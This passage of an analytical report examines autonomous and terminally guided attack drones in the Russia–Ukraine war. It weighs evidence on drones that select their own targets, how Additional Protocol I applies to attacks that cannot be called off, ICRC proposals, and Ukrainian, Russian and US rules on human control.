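The software also did not choose the people who died. They died because the drone hit a building in its way, which a drone flying to stored coordinates could also have done. A pilot watching live video might have flown around the building, or seen the people and turned away. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone fitted with such a system. That description is accurate whether or not the system had picked a target. *Fully autonomous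 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) makes a broader claim, that these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. But drones and missiles flying to stored coordinates had killed people long before this without anyone in control at the end.

Local air defence officials say Russia has aimed these drones at petrol station pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. Kramer reports that the reason is unclear. Petrol stations may be convenient for testing because they stay in one place, their tanks have a distinctive shape, and a large fire is easy to confirm from news reports when the drone sends back no video.

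The drone very likely flew without an operator, and it could likely select a target within the area it was sent to. It is not known whether it had selected one when it hit the wall.

### The "Terminator" test

Ukraine may have let drones choose their own targets two years earlier. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a test described by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who now works for a drone start-up. He spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

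Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode". According to craigssmith, the drones flew towards the battlefield, then switched to onboard software that searched for targets inside a defined area. After the switch, they sent no video and nobody could contact them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

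Later accounts differ in the details. Tom's Hardware places the attack near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) mentions only Bakhmut and says two soldiers were killed, rather than "a couple". Two months later, the same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) put the test near Chasiv Yar, around the middle of 2024. These locations are compatible, since Chasiv Yar lies just west of Bakhmut and the front ran between them for much of that year. The articles all retell one man's account, so they do not corroborate each other.

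Kokhanovskyy has a stake in the subject because he is developing a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. But he volunteered a story that embarrasses a government whose embassy was hosting him, and he claimed only a modest result.

The inspection after the test is weak evidence of what the ten drones hit. A piloted drone can film bodies and a wrecked truck, but the footage does not show what hit them, and artillery and ordinary FPVs were also killing soldiers in that sector. Without video from the ten drones, the crews would also have needed to film the area shortly before the test to link the damage to them, and the accounts mention no such flight.

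If the soldiers were not in the truck, the ten drones hit three targets in total. That is a hit rate of at most 30%, no better than good pilots were achieving by hand. One academic consulted by New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop works better. That could explain why the test was reportedly never repeated, but so could Ukraine's rule or fear that the drones would hit Ukrainian soldiers.

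Kokhanovskyy's description also suggests that the software did little to distinguish between targets. If it attacked everything it detected, the people who drew the boundary of the search area made the only real judgement about who would die. That might work over a strip of front line that holds only enemy soldiers, but not over a town.

### Fedorov's account of trials in Crimea

The most senior person to describe such a weapon is Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026 after six months in the post. In an interview on 30 July, he told Kramer (2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*) that in strikes on occupied Crimea, Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He said nobody was mass-producing it.

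This is better evidence that Ukraine has tried such drones than Kokhanovskyy's account, because Fedorov had until recently run the ministry responsible. But he was not a neutral witness. He has long campaigned for robots to replace soldiers, and he mentioned the drone among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. He gave no dates and did not say how many drones flew, what they attacked or whether they hit their targets.

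Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean strikes, but this is weak evidence that nobody died. The drones sent back no video, and the Russian authorities who control Crimea might not know, or announce, that a drone had chosen its own target.

Crimea is a logical place for such a trial. It lies beyond the reach of an ordinary FPV's radio link or fibre-optic cable, so a pilot would need a satellite link or a chain of relays to stay in control. It also holds a lot of Russian military equipment.

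Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, however, says in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike. The statement accompanied trials in which seven companies tested guidance for hitting moving ground targets. The ministry also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Both accounts can be true if the ministry was describing weapons in regular use and Fedorov was describing an experiment. In that case, the ministry's assurance does not cover everything Ukraine has flown in combat.

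### Does the V2U select its targets?

The longest-running dispute concerns the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukraine first recovered in 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence said that June that the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets", as quoted in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). But RBC-Ukraine reported that these early V2Us also had the phone-network modem, and Calibre Defence concluded that an operator could use it to attack a target manually. It is therefore impossible to tell from a hit alone whether a pilot or the software chose the target.

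That month the Institute for the Study of War said that such drones in general still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and usually needed some communication with that operator. The modem in the early V2Us fits that assessment, but the lack of one in the V2Us recovered that autumn does not.

CSIS (2026) judged in April that the V2U was "likely" fully autonomous, partly because of the drones' behaviour, including flight through jamming and "independent target selection". This behaviour is hard to interpret from the ground. A V2U that dives on a building may have recognised it or flown to coordinates stored before launch.

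A strike by a V2U with no modem on a truck that arrived after the drone took off would settle the question. Nobody could have given the drone the truck's location, so its software must have found the truck. Investigators would need proof of when the truck arrived, and either the intact wreck or other good evidence that the drone carried no modem. No published case includes both.

*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Bondar and a colleague that appeared after a presidential memorandum of June 2026, adds to the confusion. It says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But its next description of the V2U calls it "fully autonomous", and it later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

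The two claims can both be true if they rely on different definitions. In the paper, end-to-end autonomy means that a machine receives a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and decides how to strike it. The American directive's definition requires only that the machine select and attack the target. A V2U that follows a programmed route and then attacks the first howitzer it recognises would meet the American definition but not the paper's. But the paper does not draw this distinction where it makes the claims. The stronger wording appears in a passage urging the United States to start experimenting before it falls behind, and a Russian lead supports that argument.

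In April, CSIS wrote that Russia kept deploying the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", but in August, Bondar called the July strike in Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of civilian deaths. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because "casualties" can include the wounded, and a documented case may require wreckage that ties a particular drone to particular deaths. Whether the July strike counts as the first depends heavily on the standard of proof.

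The V2U could probably select some kinds of target by late 2025. Calibre Defence explains that software can recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers fairly easily because they look like little else on a battlefield. But both armies also use civilian vehicles to carry soldiers to the front, and the drone would practically have to see uniformed soldiers getting into one to recognise it as military.

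### When there is no link to lose

A drone without a radio or cable has no link to its operator, so it has no lost-link default. Its abort window, the time in which a person can still call off the attack, closes at launch. In the "Terminator" test, the window may have stayed open slightly longer, until the drones switched to searching.

Militarnyi gives the V2U a cruising speed of 60 km/h and a flight time of up to an hour. If a V2U without a modem flies to an area 40 kilometres away, nobody can stop it for 40 minutes, compared with 72 seconds for a fast FPV that loses its link straight after locking on at 2 kilometres. The FPV's pilot has at least seen the target shortly before losing the link, while the crew of a drone with no radio may have only a photograph from that morning, or no picture of the target at all.

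The people sheltering by the wall in Zaporizhzhia may not have been there when the drone took off. The Russian crew had no way to know people were there or to turn the drone away.

Flying without a radio link defeats jammers and radio detectors, leaving defenders with nets, guns, interceptors and decoys. It also protects the crew, which matters because, as Kramer notes, pilots have become prime targets.

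Designers could keep some ability to abort an attack without letting jammers stop it. A drone could carry a receiver that accepted only a coded abort signal, transmit nothing itself, and continue unless it received the code. Jamming would then block the abort but not the attack. The code would need protection against forgery, since an enemy who copied it could turn every drone away. Someone would also have to see a reason to abort, perhaps through a reconnaissance drone watching the area. The Molniyas recovered without antennas could not have received such a signal.

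### Does finishing attacks lead to choosing targets?

Many people who worry about terminal guidance worry mostly about what comes after it. craigssmith argues that the gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit. Some drones can already navigate, keep going through jamming and complete the strike, and need a person only to choose the target.

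The hardware supports this view, since the same add-on modules can carry both target recognition and guidance, according to CSIS. A drone that can identify a truck and steer into it needs only an instruction to attack without waiting for the pilot, which a software update can add. Small Wars Journal's August article warns that armies write their rules for equipment that changes little after purchase, while software updates can expand what a weapon does and spread quickly across units. Commanders under pressure may treat removing the human from the decision as a practical necessity long before anyone approves it.

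Jamming also gives armies a reason to lock drones on to targets earlier, and then to let drones find targets without a pilot. If the link fails before the target comes into view, the pilot cannot mark it, and the drone must abort the attack, hit a fixed point or search for a target itself. An army that already lets drones fly unsupervised for the last minute may find it easier to extend that to ten minutes.

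But people still have to decide to take that step, and most of the technology in use does not make it automatic. A simple tracker does not identify the object it follows, so changing its settings will not make it look for tanks. Its owner would have to add a recognition network, training images and usually a more powerful computer. A drone flying out of contact with its pilot also needs a way to navigate. Somebody must then load the target categories, set the area and launch the drone knowing that nobody will see what it attacks. Within about 20 kilometres, an army can instead avoid jamming by using fibre-optic cable and keep the pilot in control.

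The order of events also does not fit well with a gradual slide from terminal guidance to target selection, because Ukraine and Russia each worked on both at the same time. If Kokhanovskyy is right, Ukraine tried out target selection in 2024, when only about 0.5% of its new drones definitely had AI guidance. Two years later, Ukrainian companies were fitting terminal guidance to tens of thousands of drones a month, while Fedorov said the drone that chose its own targets was not in mass production. Russia used the V2U in early 2025, before specialists found the simpler Seeker lock on its Gerans.

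The Ukrainian news site Gordon reported in August 2026 that some Ukrainian manufacturers were not yet letting drones choose their own targets because they considered the risks too high for now. One asked who would be responsible if a child died. The article also says experts are sure that all attack drones will soon choose their own targets. Such predictions deserve some caution, since Azhnyuk's forecast that most frontline drones would have terminal guidance by mid-2026 appears to have been too optimistic.

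The "Terminator" test supports both views. The word "mode" suggests that the quadcopters' target selection could be switched on or off. But by Kokhanovskyy's account, Ukraine used the mode once and then apparently did not use it again for two years.

On this evidence, letting software choose targets is a separate decision from adding terminal guidance, but terminal guidance makes it cheaper and easier. The risk of sliding from one to the other is low for drones that only track what a pilot has marked, considerably higher for drones that already recognise vehicles, and highest on long flights, where neither cable nor radio can reliably keep a pilot in control. The change could also be hard to detect from outside. A missing antenna gave away the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia, but a drone that kept its antenna and received new software would leave much the same wreckage whether a pilot or the software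 had picked the target.

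## Can an attack that cannot be called off respect the laws of war?

An attack that cannot be called off can often respect the laws of war, but much depends on what the pilot locked onto, how long the drone flies alone and whether the crew had another way to attack. The laws of war don't prohibit weapons merely because nobody can recall them. But attackers must keep checking their targets for as long as that is feasible, and what this requires of a crew that expects to lose its link is debatable.

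### The treaty rules

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. It binds both Russia and Ukraine. The treaty's entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database dates Russia's ratification to September 1989, in Soviet times, and Ukraine's to January 1990, and lists no withdrawal by either. In October 2019, however, Russia withdrew a Soviet declaration that had accepted the authority of an international fact-finding commission, according to the treaty records of the UN agency WIPO. That makes outside investigation harder, but it doesn't change what Russian forces must do in battle.

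| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 36 | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. |
| 41 | Nobody may attack a person who has clearly signalled surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless, so long as that person does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. |
| 48 and 52 | Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. |
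| 50 | If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. |
| 57 | Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that civilian harm would be excessive. |

Lawyers call the duty in Articles 48 and 52 "distinction". Article 52 also requires attackers to presume that objects such as houses and schools are civilian if their use is in doubt.

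"Feasible" means practically possible under the military and humanitarian circumstances. When Australia and Austria ratified the Protocol, each declared that commanders have to decide based on the information available to them at the time. On that view, a court should not condemn a pilot because of facts that became known only after the strike. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, the practical meaning of these precautions remains controversial in many cases.

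### Who has to notice that something has changed?

Under Article 57, the duty to cancel an attack begins when a problem "becomes apparent". Once a drone has lost its link, nobody may notice a problem, or the people who notice may be unable to do anything about it. A reconnaissance drone often watches the target during an FPV attack, so the crew could see a family walk up to the truck and have no way to turn the attack drone away.

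On one reading of Article 57, the pilot fulfils the duty at lock-on, having by then identified the target, looked for civilians and judged the likely harm. After the link fails, the pilot can no longer cancel the attack, and the article doesn't require the impossible. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023) lends this some support. It found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions, within limits, to help carry out their duties on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

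On a stricter reading, the choice of weapon matters. If a crew knows that jamming will cut the link and picks a drone that carries on regardless, it has itself made cancelling impossible and can hardly use that as an excuse. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) contains much of the reasoning for this view. It says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precaution on their own, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack. It adds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the other weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the attacker may have to use it.

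The ICRC's passage on choosing another weapon is about systems that select their own targets, and its analysis excludes weapons that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation or "locking on" to pre-defined targets. Applying the argument to a locked FPV is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since Article 57 covers every means of attack. The argument is weaker for an FPV because the pilot has chosen a particular object and seen what was around it.

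Under the stricter reading, the answer depends on what else the crew could have used. If a fibre-optic drone is ready to fly and the target is parked beside a clinic, sending a drone that nobody can stop is hard to justify. If the unit has waited two months for cable, or the route runs through trees that would snag it, the choice may be between the locked drone, an artillery shell with several times as much explosive, and no attack. The crew can also take simple precautions, such as locking on later, approaching from a side where a miss would land in a field, or waiting for the truck to leave the village.

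The longer the drone flies unsupervised, the more the pilot also has to check beforehand. The ICRC says users of autonomous weapons must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. For a locked drone, a rough measure is how far a person could walk before the strike. In 18 seconds, a person can walk 25 metres, so the pilot needs to know that there are no civilians within the warhead's reach of the target or 25 metres beyond it. In 72 seconds, a person can walk 100 metres, and the area within walking distance is 16 times as large. The pilot can inspect the smaller area in the video before locking on, but often not the larger one. If the target is driving, the area moves with it, possibly into streets the pilot has never seen.

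Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), which two legal officers of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces co-wrote, recommends that an autonomous system return, shut down or neutralise itself if it loses communication. The guidelines define an autonomous system as one that can select and attack targets by itself, so this recommendation does not directly cover a drone that only follows a target its pilot has marked.

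The guidelines' advice for all drones is harder to reconcile with continuing the mission by default when the link is lost. Crews should take all feasible measures to reduce incidental harm after losing control, including emergency termination "where appropriate". Before launch, they use a checklist to confirm, among other things, that they have activated termination modes such as return-to-base or self-neutralisation. If they can't confirm every point, they need a superior's authorisation to launch. Taken literally, this means a crew would need that authorisation to fly a drone set to continue after losing its link. However, the guidelines are only recommendations, and because of the words "where appropriate", it could be argued that completing an attack on a verified target is safer than terminating it.

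### A tank, a truck and an ambulance

Suppose a pilot locks onto a tank from 500 metres and a jammer cuts the link immediately. The drone, flying at 100 km/h, hits 18 seconds later. The ICRC classes tanks as military objectives "by nature", so their status depends much less on how they are being used. The tank will almost certainly still be a lawful target when the drone hits. If the pilot saw no civilians who could come within reach of the blast, the attack is lawful even under the stricter reading, unless another weapon would have significantly reduced the risk to civilians.

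The attack could still go wrong if the tank stops beside an occupied house, because the drone would follow it there, or if the crew climbs out and surrenders. The tank could also already be a wreck, and hitting it again would usually bring no military advantage. The pilot has to rule that out before lock-on because the software may be unable to distinguish a wreck from a working tank.

Suppose the target is a truck carrying soldiers, who jump out and raise their hands after the link has failed. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as having surrendered. The pilot can't see the soldiers and so doesn't recognise that they have surrendered. The strike is probably lawful judged by what the pilot knew at lock-on, much as it would be if the soldiers had raised their hands while a shell was in the air.

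The argument about choosing a different weapon is weaker for surrendering soldiers than for civilians. Article 57's provisions on choosing weapons and on excessive harm refer to civilian harm and don't mention surrendering soldiers, who have to rely mainly on Article 41 and the general duty to verify the target. The truck may also remain a lawful target after its occupants have left it, even if they are standing dangerously close.

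Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians* reports that soldiers in this war have surrendered to drones. It quotes an ICRC spokesperson as saying that nobody who signals an intention to surrender may be attacked. The Ukrainian guidelines advise crews to use drones, where feasible, to pass on instructions for a safe surrender. This works only if someone is watching the drone's video. A soldier on the ground cannot tell whether an approaching drone still has a pilot, so wider use of drones that fly on alone could make surrender seem pointless.

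Using these weapons at a large enough scale could also violate the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors). The ICRC argues that an army could breach this rule by sending swarms of autonomous weapons against people if the weapons cannot recognise surrender or serious wounds. A single FPV drone that flies its last ten seconds without a pilot is far from that, since a soldier can't surrender to a bullet in flight either. Large numbers of drones hunting individual soldiers for minutes at a time, with nobody watching, would come much closer to breaching the rule.

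In the worst of the three outcomes, the lock jumps to an ambulance. Suppose the pilot marks a military truck, the link fails, and the truck passes an ambulance. The tracker switches to the ambulance, and the drone hits it. Medical vehicles have special protection, and this one was never a lawful target. A pilot with a working link might have seen the marker jump and turned the drone away.

Nobody chose to attack the ambulance, which makes criminal liability hard to establish. The Protocol lists attacks on civilians as grave breaches only when somebody commits them wilfully. The crew or its commanders may still have breached their duty to take precautions if they could have foreseen the error. The ICRC says that anyone who uses a bomb guided by GPS or laser has to understand how false signals or smoke affect it. By the same reasoning, a crew that relies on a tracker needs to know what it does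 when two vehicles pass each other.

Suppose the guidance software switches to another vehicle in 2% of attacks. In 1,000 attacks on a road that only the army uses, about 20 drones would hit the wrong military vehicle. If half the traffic were civilian, about ten of those 20 would hit civilian vehicles. The software is equally reliable on both roads, but a commander has much more reason to forbid its use on the second. The ICRC similarly distinguishes weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which no army may use anywhere, from weapons that become indiscriminate because of where or how an army uses them.

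A legal review under Article 36 should identify this kind of error before the weapon reaches the front. Reviewers would need test results for crossing traffic, trees and lost links, as well as hit rates on a clear range. The ICRC says a state must repeat the review after a modification that changes how a weapon works or what effects it has. Software for terminal guidance changes quickly. NORDA's fivefold increase in range, for example, lets a drone fly unsupervised for up to five times as long. A change of that size could well require a new review, even though the drone and its warhead stay the same.

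### Shells and missiles cannot be recalled either

Besides artillery, armies use fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves after launch so that the crew can leave or take cover. The Maverick works much like an FPV with terminal guidance. A pilot locks the missile's camera onto a vehicle, launches it and can then turn away while it follows the vehicle. If Article 57 required every attacker to be able to cancel an attack until impact, it would outlaw both artillery and fire-and-forget missiles, and states clearly don't read it that way.

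This is a good answer to the claim that a lost link makes an attack unlawful in itself. It doesn't justify every attack by a drone that has lost its link, partly because drones behave differently from shells and missiles. A shell cannot follow its target into a village, and although a missile can, it usually flies so fast that the target has little time to get there. A drone that locks on from 2 kilometres away can give the target more than a minute to do so.

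Price also affects how armies use these weapons. A guided missile can cost as much as a hundred or more FPVs, so crews tend to keep missiles for tanks and other valuable equipment. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars is cheap enough to send after one soldier, whose legal status can change in a second if he is wounded or surrenders. Past use of missiles against tanks is therefore of little help in judging drone attacks on individual people.

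The comparison with artillery shells also does not show that recall was impossible for this particular attack. A gunner cannot recall a shell, but a drone crew can sometimes keep control of its drone through a fibre-optic cable. Whether that is feasible depends on the equipment the unit has. As fibre-optic drones become more common, crews attacking targets within their range will find it harder to argue that they had no alternative.

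### A jammed drone has to come down somewhere

Hitting a verified military target may well be better than dropping a live warhead at random, but whether it is safer for civilians depends largely on what is below the drone.

Suppose civilian buildings cover 2% of the ground in a farming area and 40% in a town, and an unsupervised lock ends on something civilian 5% of the time. Over the farmland, a drone that falls when jammed would hit something civilian in 2% of cases, and one that continues would do so in 5%. Over the town, the figures would be 40% and 5%. The case for continuing is strongest over a town, but a lock is also most likely to slip there, and a target can most easily move next to civilians. A crew that expects jamming over a town should consider another route or weapon before launching.

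Besides falling or continuing its attack, a drone could also disarm its warhead before it crashes, or steer towards open ground that the crew has marked in advance. Developers could provide either function, so the danger of a random fall is a weak reason to accept every attack that continues.

### Does guidance spare bystanders?

A more accurate weapon can reduce civilian harm, mainly by missing less often. If 40% of a crew's drones hit, an average of 1.5 miss for every one that hits. If guidance raises the hit rate to 60%, that falls by more than half, to about 0.7. An FPV drone also carries far less explosive than a typical heavy artillery shell, so replacing shellfire with a few guided drones may well protect people who live nearby.

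The benefit shrinks if better guidance leads to more attacks. A crew that hits 60% of the time and doubles its number of hits would still have about 93% as many stray drones as before. It might also accept targets close to houses that it would previously have refused. Accuracy doesn't help if the target is wrong, because a drone locked onto an ambulance will hit it as precisely as it would hit a tank. A fibre-optic drone with a skilled pilot may be equally accurate while still letting the pilot call off the attack.

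These claims are hard to test against actual civilian casualties. The drone involved in the July 2026 deaths in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no operator at any point in its flight, so those deaths are not evidence about drones that lose a pilot after lock-on. The V2U, which CSIS has linked to civilian casualties, also has no operator when it flies without a modem.

Investigators could attribute a death to terminal guidance only if they knew that the software was steering, that it hit something other than what the pilot had marked, and that the pilot could otherwise have prevented it. The wreckage of an FPV with a guidance module establishes none of these, because pilots can also fly such drones by hand. The crew's own video would be more useful, but it ends or breaks up when the link fails. Another drone might film the strike, but the unit holding the footage has little reason to publish a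 mistake.

Autonomous terminal guidance has almost certainly steered drones into the wrong object, as when a Lancet hit a pile of debris instead of an armoured vehicle. The same error would endanger any civilians near the target.

### Recognising an object is not recognising a lawful target

Software that labels an object "truck" classifies it by appearance. Article 52 requires an attacker to know what the truck contributes to the enemy's military action and what advantage destroying it would bring at that moment, both of which can differ between two identical trucks on the same road.

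The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while the army is using it. If the army returns it to its owner in the afternoon, an attack that would have been lawful in the morning is unlawful, though the vehicle looks the same on camera. The ICRC also warns that a weapon built to find soldiers' utility trucks could strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. This is a serious problem in Ukraine, where both armies use ordinary cars and vans near the front.

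Many places serve both civilians and soldiers. A hotel can become a military objective while troops are staying in it, and a bridge can become one when enemy forces are about to cross. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, even perfect recognition of a propane tank would not have shown whether the petrol station supplied the army, how much that mattered, or how many people were waiting to refuel. Someone would have had to find that out and then decide whether the expected civilian harm was excessive.

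A high confidence score does not settle legal doubt either, because the doubt that matters under Article 52 may be about who is inside a truck or where they are going. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% would reduce mistaken labels but would not resolve that doubt.

It is even harder to tell whether a person may lawfully be attacked. According to the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, but one who takes them to help the enemy loses protection during the act. A camera could record the same movements in both cases. Armies also have not agreed on a single sign of surrender. The ICRC lists France and Belgium among the countries that treat a white flag as a sign of intent to surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that treat it as a request to talk.

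Software may briefly mistake a soldier who is putting down his rifle and raising his hands for one about to lift a rifle and fire. Someone lying still may be unconscious or taking aim. Human pilots make these mistakes too, especially through a poor analogue picture, and some may ignore a surrender they have understood. But a pilot can wait, look again or ask someone who has been watching the position. A recognition network can do this only if its developers have given it the relevant information and a way to use it.

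These limits matter less when the software only follows a target that a person has identified. The pilot can make the legal judgement before lock-on, and the tracker only has to stay on the same object. The limits matter much more if the software moves the pilot's rough mark onto a nearby car, or loses the target behind trees and picks a similar vehicle that emerges. In either case, the drone may attack a different vehicle from the one the pilot judged.

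### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC's proposed bans on autonomous weapons would not cover ordinary terminal guidance, because the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just for locking onto a pre-defined target. It defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. It wants a treaty banning two groups of these weapons: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people directly.

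For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on duration, area and number of strikes. They could attack only military objectives by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time. Where that was impossible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or neutralise itself. A drone that searches a public road for supply trucks or a city for propane tanks would probably fail several of these conditions.

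The ICRC objects most strongly to autonomous weapons that target people. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) said it was difficult to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. In November, its president, Spoljaric (2026), made the broader case to the UN Security Council for keeping warfare within human control.

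In Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser in the ICRC's unit for arms and the conduct of hostilities, pressed for a binding treaty by 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes her as saying in August 2026, "There's a need, clearly, for clarity", and calls the term "autonomous" ambiguous.

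A drone whose terminal guidance follows one marked truck falls outside the ICRC's definition. An update that let the drone choose another target after losing the truck would probably bring it within the definition, even though the pilot would still mark a target and flip the same switch. The position paper does not discuss drones that regain a lost lock, and states have yet to agree on binding rules that would settle the question. In November 2026, the ICRC (2026) regretted that a review conference in Geneva had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate such rules.

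## Who is supposed to keep control, and do the rules ensure it?

No rule publicly known to bind Ukrainian or Russian forces limits how long an attack drone may fly when no one can stop it. Ukraine's defence ministry reportedly requires a person to verify the target. American policy depends on who selects the target, and the UN talks have not yet produced a rule.

### What Ukraine's defence ministry requires

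In August 2026 UNITED24 Media reported that the ministry bans fully autonomous operation and that a person must check the target "in the final stages of interception". The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the ministry has set a condition for its own forces and the government has not adopted a general policy. But the article cites no document for the ministry's rule, so it is hard to tell what the rule covers.

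"Interception" usually means stopping incoming drones. The rule may cover only interceptors, or the word may loosely describe the last part of any attack. Kokhanovskyy, the developer who wants Ukraine to relax the rule, is working on interceptors.

Ukraine had even fewer written rules a year earlier. CSIS's 2025 study, by Kateryna Bondar, found no legal definition of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that there was no legislation, only a white paper with no legal force in which the digital ministry promised both to comply with international law and not to limit military AI. The rule reported in 2026 appears stricter, but it is unclear when it took effect, and therefore whether Ukraine's reported trials of drones that chose their own targets, near Bakhmut and over Crimea, broke it.

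Bondar said Ukraine kept people involved for safety more than for ethics. Every branch of the military she spoke to said it did not yet trust the technology, because the software made too many mistakes. It once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the military decided not to delegate such decisions because of the error. This is a strong reason for caution near the front, where both armies' soldiers are close together. It weakens as the software improves and hardly applies over Crimea, where a mistake is unlikely to hit Ukrainian troops.

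She also described a common view that a person must be able to intervene and stop a strike. A pilot cannot do this once an FPV has lost its link. The strike can still satisfy the ministry's rule as reported, because the pilot verified the target before locking on. But if "final stages" means the last few seconds, a lock from 2 kilometres away, more than a minute before impact, may come too early.

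### Russian policy

Less is public about Russia's rules. In the UN talks, Russia has long argued that each state should decide what form human control takes. Its draft AI law exempts defence altogether.

Russian practice differs by weapon. People on the ground select the Lancet's targets, but no one could have approved targets during flight for the V2Us recovered without modems. If those V2Us selected their own targets, as CSIS thinks likely, Russia either has no general requirement for human approval or does not enforce it.

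In ordinary attacks, both armies keep people involved because the work requires them. CSIS says three to six people typically take part when one FPV drone hits a target, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides to attack. An army short of soldiers has good reason to reduce that number, and custom alone would not prevent it from removing the person who decides.

### Approving an attack and being able to stop it

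If "human in the loop" means that a person must approve each attack, a pilot who marks a truck is in the loop even if the link fails a second later. If it means that a person can still step in, as in the view Bondar described, the pilot is in the loop only until the link fails.

Officials can therefore truthfully say that a human made the final decision in every attack, even if nobody could have stopped any of the drones during their last minute of flight. This assurance would be more informative if they also said when the person made the decision and whether they could still change it afterwards.

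CSIS expects people to move eventually from "in" the loop to "on" it, supervising weapons and intervening only when something goes wrong. Jamming makes this much harder to rely on, because a supervisor needs a link until impact, while a pilot who approves each target needs one only until lock-on. At a jammed front, a supervisor may be unable to intervene at the moment it becomes necessary.

### Three drones under the American definition

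The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not bind Ukraine or Russia, but its definitions provide a clear way to classify their drones.

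| Drone | Who selects the target? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| FPV locked onto one truck | The pilot, before the link fails | Semi-autonomous |
| FPV that searches for the truck again after losing it | The pilot if the drone finds the same truck, the software if it settles on another | Disputable |
| Drone with no radio | A person if it flies to stored coordinates, the software if it searches for kinds of object | Depends on what it does when it arrives |

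The second drone is the hardest to classify. Suppose the marked truck drives behind some trees, two similar trucks come out, and the software picks one. A strict reader would say that the drone can select a target by itself, so it is autonomous even in attacks where it happens to pick the right truck. The manufacturer could reply that the drone is *intended* to hit only the pilot's truck, and that hitting the other one is a malfunction, like a missile going astray. That reply is convincing if the software aborts the attack when the match is uncertain, but much less so if the developers loosened the matching criteria so that fewer attacks would fail.

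The wording also covers groups, so if the pilot selected a whole convoy, any truck in it would be a selected target, and a drone that switched between trucks would stay semi-autonomous. An army could stretch this by defining a group so broadly, for example as every vehicle in a map square, that little would remain of the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

Under this definition, whether a drone is autonomous depends on who or what chose the target, not on whether the drone has a radio link. A drone with no radio that flies to a building somebody chose before launch is not autonomous, although nobody can recall it. A drone that searches for trucks and attacks them is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and could call it off. The definition therefore does not establish whether anyone still has control.

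DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) explains that the directive makes certain senior officials responsible for overseeing how the military develops, tests, fields and uses autonomous weapons, with some exceptions. The directive does not ban these weapons outright. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through this oversight process.

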